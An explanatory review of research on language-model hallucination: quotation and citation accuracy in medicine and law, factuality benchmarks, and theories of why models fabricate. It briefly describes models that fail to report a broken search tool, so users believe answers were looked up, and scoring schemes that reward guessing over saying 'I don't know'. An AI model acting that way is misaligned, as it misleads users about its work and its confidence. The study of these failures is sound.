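| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
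| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.8% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.6% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

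The first column gives a share of quotations, and the other three give shares of all the claims the model made.

Eleven of the 14 models copied almost perfectly, and only about 1.4% of their 8,566 quotations failed the check. None of the 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 failed, and all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched to the character. The other three models are small, and between a fifth and a third of their quotations failed. Some of their low scores come from ignoring the required format. For example, GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where they covered few claims.

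These failure rates can't be compared with the BBC's 13% to measure progress, because the clinical models were given the right text and explicitly told to copy it, while the news chatbots had to search the open web and weren't told to quote exactly. It is fairer to compare models within the study, which all received the same instructions. OpenAI's older small model, GPT-4.1 mini, copied 66% of its quotations correctly, compared with 99% for its successor GPT-5 mini and 94% for the later GPT-5.4 mini. This is good evidence that small models have improved at copying, although the newest of the three was not the best.

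Genuine quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The quotation beside it recommended the aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. In most such cases, the claim added a detail that was not in the quotation. Other claims made a recommendation stronger or widened the group of patients it applied to. Quotations that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

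A claim can be correct without full support. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections for the missing evidence, it found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. Claude had mostly read the right text but quoted too little of it. Long sentences explain part of the problem, because a claim with more details needs more support, but both of the larger Claude models scored below GPT-5.4 on short, medium and long claims. Instructions to support every point of a claim helped most of the models to some degree, but the accuracy of their quotations stayed about the same.

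The researchers acknowledge that the test was close to a best case, because the answer was always somewhere in the guidelines. A model with no good passage to quote might be more likely to invent one. One of the models under test also served as the judge, though checks with two alternative judges found no sign that it favoured its own output.

### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

References are harder to get right when the chatbot has to find them itself. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five medical students turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. The questions covered hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, a childhood hip disorder and cancer in the thigh bone. Each student asked the paid version of ChatGPT all 70 questions in February and March 2026. ChatGPT could search the web but did not have to, and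 the students did not record when it did.

The 350 responses contained 2,736 references. The study classed 7.13% of these as fabricated, but its definition included works missing from PubMed, so a few may be real. All seven details checked were correct in 49.34% of references. The PubMed ID was wrong most often, in 37% of references, followed by the title in 31%. Only 28 responses (8%) had no errors in any reference.

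The errors suggest that the model filled gaps from memory. ChatGPT blended the titles of similar studies and added authors who had worked on related papers. Some PMIDs were off by one digit. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages usually were too, as would happen if the model had mixed up two papers. ChatGPT seemed to cite studies with distinctive titles and authors more accurately.

Errors were concentrated in some responses. A typical response had eight references, and if each had an independent 49% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the observed 8%. ChatGPT may have searched for some questions and answered others from memory, but without records of the searches this is a guess.

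The researchers decline to call ChatGPT-5's 7.13% an improvement on GPT-4o mini's 7.9%, because the earlier figure came from a study of 2,556 references with different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions. They also could not tell exactly which version of ChatGPT-5 had answered. Even without these differences, chance could easily explain a gap of less than one percentage point in samples of this size.

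They also describe 49.34% as an upper limit on how reliable the references are, because nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations. Only one person, a student, checked each reference, so the counts probably include a few mistakes.

### Systems tied to a fixed collection

A developer can prevent more of these errors by restricting the chatbot to a collection of real documents. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, draws on the published medical literature. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four general chatbots in April 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions that parents have about surgery for hypospadias, a condition present from birth in which the urethra opens on the underside of the penis. Two reviewers searched for every reference the chatbots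 gave in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and a Chinese database.

| Chatbot | Citations | Fabricated, out of all citations | Fabricated, out of those naming a particular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 (0%) | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 0 (0%) | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 (15%) | 5 of 12 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 4 (24%) | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 13 (33%) | 13 of 19 |

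All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were real and verifiable. Gemini also fabricated nothing, but 34 of its 40 citations only mentioned a guideline in general terms. Such vague citations avoid fabrication but give the reader nothing to look up. The last column excludes them, and the general chatbots' record looks much worse there. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of the 19 works it named.

OpenEvidence still gave the most dangerous advice. Eight specialists checked all 50 answers for safety problems without knowing which chatbot had written them. They raised nine flags at the most severe level, five of them for OpenEvidence. In one answer it recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for the milder form of the condition. Experts also ranked its answers last for quality. Kang and colleagues note that an answer can avoid a safety flag by being vague, but this doesn't explain why Gemini received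 no severe flags, since the experts ranked its answers first.

Ten questions about one operation are too few to rate OpenEvidence as a whole, and the chatbots have changed since. The study shows that a chatbot can give bad advice even when its references are perfect. It did not establish whether the cited papers were weak or off topic, or whether the chatbot misread them.

The fabrication rate also drops close to zero when a model only has to choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the titles and abstracts of 30 real computing papers and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten of them. No model averaged more than 1.2% hallucinated references per prompt. The models ranged from GPT-4.1 mini, which failed a third of the quotation checks in the clinical study, to Claude Opus 4.8. Even a weak model rarely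 invented a reference, so the low rates are mostly due to the list.

The researchers focused more on which real papers the models chose. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance, and models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight human experts showed no comparable preference, although one of them did most of the work. Literature reviews written this way could have accurate reference lists and still all overlook the same studies.

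Lawyers have had research tools that draw on databases of real cases for several years. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading ones and found errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. The database makes it easier to cite a case that exists, but the tool still has to pick a relevant one and describe it correctly.

### What retrieval leaves for the reader to check

Retrieval prevents fabricated references most reliably when the software supplies the record and the model only points to it. When the model writes out the title, authors and PMID itself, as ChatGPT-5 apparently did, many of the old errors return. Developers could avoid most of them by having the software fill in those details from the database.

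Invented quotations are nearly as easy to stop, at least when the software has fetched the source. The exact-match check in the clinical study is an ordinary text search, which a chatbot could run before showing an answer, removing any quotation that fails. The check would not help when a chatbot attributes words to a person without citing a particular document, or when a newspaper has already misquoted someone. A chatbot that searches the web can still copy errors from its sources, and the bixonimania case suggests that searching can also introduce new ones.

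The hardest failure to remove is a citation to a real source that does not support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether a second model could catch this failure in American legal citations. A court filing shows why it is difficult. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, with a correct reference, and quoted it as holding that "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The sentence expresses a familiar principle, but it does not appear in the cited opinion.

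Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and corrupted some of them, either by substituting an unrelated case or by changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then read each legal passage with the text of the cited case or page and decided whether that text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic.

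Newer models were not consistently better at checking page citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages, while GPT-5.4 caught 60% with extended reasoning and 49% without it. But GPT-4o also rejected 35% of the correct citations, against 13% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected the fewest, at 4%, but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. When the models were told to check the cited page specifically, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Some of the supposed errors may have been harmless, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with 88% of the labels for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

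## Tests of factual accuracy from GPT-4o to the models of late 2026

Developers mostly measure false claims by asking models large sets of factual questions, usually with web search turned off. They can ask successive models the same questions, which few of the studies of chatbots' references did, so these tests are some of the best evidence on whether models have become more accurate. The answer, however, depends on which rate one looks at.

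### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in October 2024, is a closed-book test of 4,326 short questions. One asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and another asks which American station first showed a Canadian reality series. Question writers had to supply a web page that supported each answer, and a second person answered each question independently. OpenAI's team kept a question only if the two answers matched and the evidence came from at least two websites (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

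The writers also tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one answered wrongly. The error rates are therefore much higher than a user would see on ordinary questions. This selection may also have raised the error rates of OpenAI's models slightly more than those of other companies' models.

A version of ChatGPT marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect, even if it expresses some uncertainty. Advice to look the answer up counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, usually because they are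 ambiguous or reputable sources disagree.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Wrong, out of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 88.7% |
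| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% |

GPT-4o got more questions right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. It answered nearly every question, while Sonnet declined to answer about a third. Similarly, among the small models, GPT-4o mini got more questions right than Claude 3 Haiku, but 91% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 79% of Haiku's. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, got more questions right than GPT-4o, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong.

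Wei and colleagues combine the two measures into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct out of all questions and the share correct out of attempted ones. This equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts. One more guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o scored 38.4, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 19% chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of nine points, a model would need to be right in more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models came close.

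The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. But when Wei and colleagues asked the same question 100 times, the answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. A model could in principle use this frequency to decide when to abstain.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, reported that SimpleQA had errors in its answer key, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics. They cut it down to 1,000 questions and called the new version SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on this version, with models answering from memory, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is a large improvement, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly and how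 many it declined to answer.

### The reversal of April 2025

A newer model can know more and still make more false claims. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published with the models in April 2025, includes results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about publicly known facts about people. o3 was the successor to o1, and o4-mini was a smaller and cheaper model. The first two rows below come from the card's table, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The other two follow if both published rates are shares of all the questions, which is the natural reading, although the card does not state this.

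| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Hallucinated, out of answered questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because small models have less world knowledge. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims, both true and false, and wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

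The explanation fits the numbers fairly well. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. But a larger share of o3's answers was also wrong, 36% against 25% for o1. If each wrong answer cancelled a right one, the older model, o1, would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

Willison thought the result was interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. His complaint is fair because outsiders can't rerun the test or see how obscure the people in it are. The result is still evidence against the idea that each new model is more reliable than the last.

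### GPT-5, with and without search

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. Both figures came from OpenAI's tests on prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI used public sets of open-ended questions to compare the models without search. It reported that GPT-5 with reasoning made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could search.

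Unlike SimpleQA, these tests use long answers that contain many claims, and another model with web access checks the claims. This is closer to ordinary use, but the result depends on the checking model and on how it divides an answer into claims. Using o3 as the baseline also makes GPT-5 look somewhat better, since o3 had done worse than its predecessor on PersonQA.

FACTS, a set of tests by Google DeepMind, gives a rough idea of how much search helps. One part tests answers from memory, and another allows web search. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives GPT-5's scores as 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts use different questions, so the gaps don't precisely measure the benefit of search, but GPT-5, which scored lower from memory, seems to have gained more from it.

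Accuracy did not improve steadily across the GPT-5 updates. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's figures for the versions that reason before answering, reports that 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% of GPT-5.1's and 0.8% of GPT-5.2's. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. Aigazine describes the fall with GPT-5.2 as 30 to 40%. By its figures, GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but 27% lower than GPT-5's, so much of the improvement made up for the accuracy lost with GPT-5.1.

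In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, its new default model for ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. The company also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which lists both figures, cautions that the 52.5% comes from OpenAI's internal prompts and that such results are very sensitive to the choice of prompts. The percentages also don't show how often either model makes false claims, since a fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both 50% reductions.

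### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs the closed-book test AA-Omniscience on models from all the main developers. The test's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero on this index. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but Grok 4 guessed less.

By 30 September 2026 the scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Google's newest large model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the table below, the "hallucination rate" again leaves out the questions a model got right. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the other two.

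| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |

In less than a year, the share of questions that OpenAI's models answered incorrectly fell from about half with GPT-5 to about a fifth with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the fall came from answering more questions correctly. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as often as GPT-5 on the questions it couldn't answer, it would have been wrong on about 30% of the test. It abstained more often, which lowered the figure to 19%. This is strong evidence of progress, because an outside company ran a closed-book test on both models and the questions should be much the same.

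GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate of 51% therefore sounds worse than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model released shortly before, had a rate of 54%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, five percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. But it made so few wrong guesses that its index was 42, against 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Readers who can look things up elsewhere would probably prefer Argon, since they need only search when it answers "I don't know". The article attributes Google's gains partly to fewer hallucinations but gives no earlier rate for comparison. It also combines all subjects, so it doesn't show whether the models did better or worse on health questions than on the rest.

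On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the test. The company removed questions that had been public or become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Accuracy now counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%.

The lowest rate reported since then belongs to Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that it had the lowest rate on 7 November among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Voss says the model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate is measured only over the questions it failed to answer correctly. Those were at most 55% of the total, so it hallucinated on at most about 2% of all the questions. The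 model was thus more reliable than the headline suggests, although the questions had changed and the number comes from a news site rather than directly from Artificial Analysis.

Voss also cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which tests whether models add false statements when they summarise a document. In July 2026 the rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and smaller model. Summarising a text accurately is evidently a separate skill from knowing facts, and newer models are not always better at it.

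### What the developers report for their latest models

OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for the new model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not state whether search was on. The benchmark very likely measures how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, for example by claiming to have used a tool it doesn't have, and has little to do with factual accuracy in subjects such as biology. OpenAI lists it under alignment rather than knowledge, and writes elsewhere in the announcement that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is about the ratio between the two scores.

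The figure also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while Sol's dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. A day later, OpenAI had restored the original numbers. Astra's improvement over Sol was therefore roughly threefold in the original version and nearly fivefold in the altered one. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and setup. Such variation is reasonable in general, but it is large relative to a rate of 2% or 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

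OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate test of factual claims, based on conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. The test records whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, with the largest gains when the models had little time to reason. It gives no rates in the text and does not state whether the models could search. The choice of conversations may also favor a new model, because an older model is known to have failed in them. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on these conversations even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

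One test in the system card measures how often a model's final message fails to mention that the search tool was broken during a task that needed a web search. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. When a model doesn't say so, a user who asked for sources would get answers from memory and assume that the model had looked them up.

The closest result for medicine comes from HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria. Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5, after OpenAI corrected a misconfigured run and adjusted for length, because long answers have more chances to meet the criteria. This is a modest gain in overall answer quality, but the scores don't measure how often the models make false medical claims, since an answer can also lose points for leaving something out.

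Anthropic scores its closed-book tests by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, much as AA-Omniscience does. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded the current Claude Fable 5.2. On 100Q-Hard, a set of hard questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, against 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a multilingual test, it got 12.1% of the questions wrong, the lowest share of any model in the comparison, but responded "unsure" to 55.2%. If its remaining responses were correct, it was wrong on about 27% of the questions it tried to answer.

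Anthropic also tests its models on questions with a false premise. Moran's requests for quotations about junk DNA and Kubacka's question about an imaginary phenomenon, from 2022 and 2023, were of this kind. Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80.0% of Anthropic's questions, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. It is unclear from the summary whether search was on for this test. Anthropic had made the questions harder, so the scores can't be compared with those in its earlier system cards. Fable 5.2 may not have the same rate, and GPT-6 Astra's results may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

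### References, quotations and copied errors in these tests

Fact tests seldom ask for a reference or an exact quotation. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 22% of that test's answers are dates, 20% are people, 19% are numbers and 15% are places. Science and technology make up 16% of the questions, or about 160, and only some of those are about biology. In the original SimpleQA, Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A model that has learned Wikipedia thoroughly could score very well and still know almost nothing about who wrote which paper on body dysmorphic disorder.

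A reference is also a longer answer than a date or a name, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers is also accurate in long ones full of facts. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" when asked for one date may still invent references to fill a list of 20 on a narrow topic.

Tests based on real conversations probably include some requests for sources, but a single overall error rate would hide how often the references are fabricated. Suppose that one claim in 200 is a reference and half of those references are fabricated. The fabricated references would add only 0.25 percentage points to the share of false claims, so a developer could halve its overall error rate without fixing any of them.

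Copied errors are even less likely to show up. SimpleQA includes a question only if two people, working from web pages, agreed on the answer. If most pages repeat a myth, this process would either drop the question or mark the myth as correct. A question about how much of the genome is junk could not be included, because the answer is disputed.

The company First Page Sage produced one of the few comparisons that count citation errors separately, and Voss reports its October 2026 figures. On the three lowest-ranked platforms, the error rate for citations was higher than the overall hallucination rate.

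## Explanations of why models fabricate, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, researchers have attributed models' errors to mistakes in the training text, the rarity of many facts in that text, and training that favours giving any answer over admitting ignorance. Each explanation fits some failures much better than others.

### Copied errors and larger models

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to provoke errors that models copy from human writing. They wrote 817 short questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. It gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for the person.

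Larger models were generally less truthful, although size improved performance on most other language tasks. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A model that fits its training text better is more likely to reproduce what people often write, including superstitions. The smallest model's answer was truthful only because it was uninformative, so part of the decline in truthfulness came from larger models giving more informative answers.

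The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions probably does not explain this result. They chose 437 of them by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test might have exploited quirks of that model. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to choose questions, showed the same decline. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Copying is therefore the best explanation for most of the false answers.

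Post-training can counteract this effect. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination cites several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the false history of junk DNA was still appearing in chatbots' answers in 2026, presumably because the people who rate answers recognise common superstitions more often than mistakes about the history of genetics.

### Facts that appear rarely

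A model is unlikely to learn a fact that its training text rarely mentions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using two large sets of factual questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of several models. The largest, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

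The counts are rough, since only 33% of 300 sampled documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. People given the background text were most accurate on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in general.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once with the relevant documents for a sample of questions removed. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy and is not merely correlated with it.

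Extrapolating from BLOOM's trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to match people on rare facts (the paper also gives a figure of one quintillion). Closed-book scores have risen so much since then that this forecast was probably too pessimistic. Retrieval was a much more practical remedy. Models given the right Wikipedia paragraph no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones.

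Much of the information in the scientific literature is rare in this sense. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 were less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. On questions about academic subjects, accuracy was about 10% overall, and GPT-4 reached only 16% even for the best-known names.

A single reference can include both common and rare details. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 were fabricated. References to more frequently cited papers were more accurate. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost perfectly. It learned titles and first authors at much lower citation counts than it did journals,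 volumes and page numbers.

Niimi also concludes that GPT-4.1 had barely learned publication years. But Niimi's earlier paper on the same references, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), lists the year among the details that GPT-4.1 tended to get right even when it got others wrong. The exact order of the details is uncertain because the evidence covers only one model, one field and 100 references. The general pattern still fits the corrupted references in biomedicine, where the title is often right and the PMID wrong.

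Few papers reach 1,200 citations, so models recall most of them imperfectly. Imperfect recall does not explain why a model gives a detail it has not learned. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but the model still filled in many fields wrongly.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that good prediction leads to false statements, even if all the training text is true. One of their examples is a sentence about what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about strangers' lunches will nearly always write false ones.

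Their argument concerns base models, which have had no post-training, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For example, a collection of text might contain ten statements of birthdays: Darwin's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure botanists once each. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing uses this share to estimate what fraction of the birthday statements in the next batch of text will be about people whose birthdays have not appeared yet.

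A model that predicts new text well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training data. Nothing in that data indicates the correct dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The argument depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Training to predict text encourages calibration, because a model that consistently gave some group of statements too much probability could improve its predictions by giving them less. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

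In OpenAI's 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extend the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

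error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which appear only once, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of its answers wrong. For the collection of ten birthdays, the third term is far larger than s, the share of examples that appear once. The formula therefore gives no useful minimum, and the example only illustrates the reasoning. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about s, so the formula's minimum is close to the lowest achievable rate when N, the number of examples, is large.

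The proof uses the fact that any language model can be turned into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier would mislabel about 10% of an equal mix of valid and false statements, the model's error rate when generating text must be at least about 20%, less some corrections. The result applies beyond birthdays, because anything that makes valid statements hard to tell from false ones will also produce errors in generated text.

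The birthday result relies on the strong assumptions that all the training examples are correct, that each right answer is chosen at random and independently of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions in use resemble those in training. The researchers expect real models to do worse, because real training text contains errors and states facts in many ways.

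The theorem does not show that a finished chatbot must fabricate, because a developer can give up calibration. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

The theorem also applies less well to scientific references than to birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears several times on the web, in indexes and on its authors' own pages. They see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. Niimi's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4.1 made mistakes even in references to papers with hundreds of citations. The theorem may be more relevant to details such as PMIDs, which appear on fewer pages.

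Kalai and Vempala's original framework doesn't explain copied errors. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the body of text the training documents come from. If that body is Wikipedia, a model that repeats a myth from Wikipedia makes no error by this definition, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

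Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer whenever it would otherwise guess. OpenAI's paper argues that the usual way of scoring models discourages this, much as a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages students to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth grades answers on a scale, and may score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer with made-up details.

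They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

An answer's average score is above zero only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which must be a slip). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. With no penalty, t is zero, and any guess that might be right has an average score above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

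Suppose two models can each correctly supply 40 of the 100 references on a test. One declines to answer the remaining 60 questions, while the other guesses and gets six right. Under ordinary scoring, the guessing model scores 46 and the other scores 40. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guessing model scores 46 − 54 × 3 = −116, while the other still scores 40.

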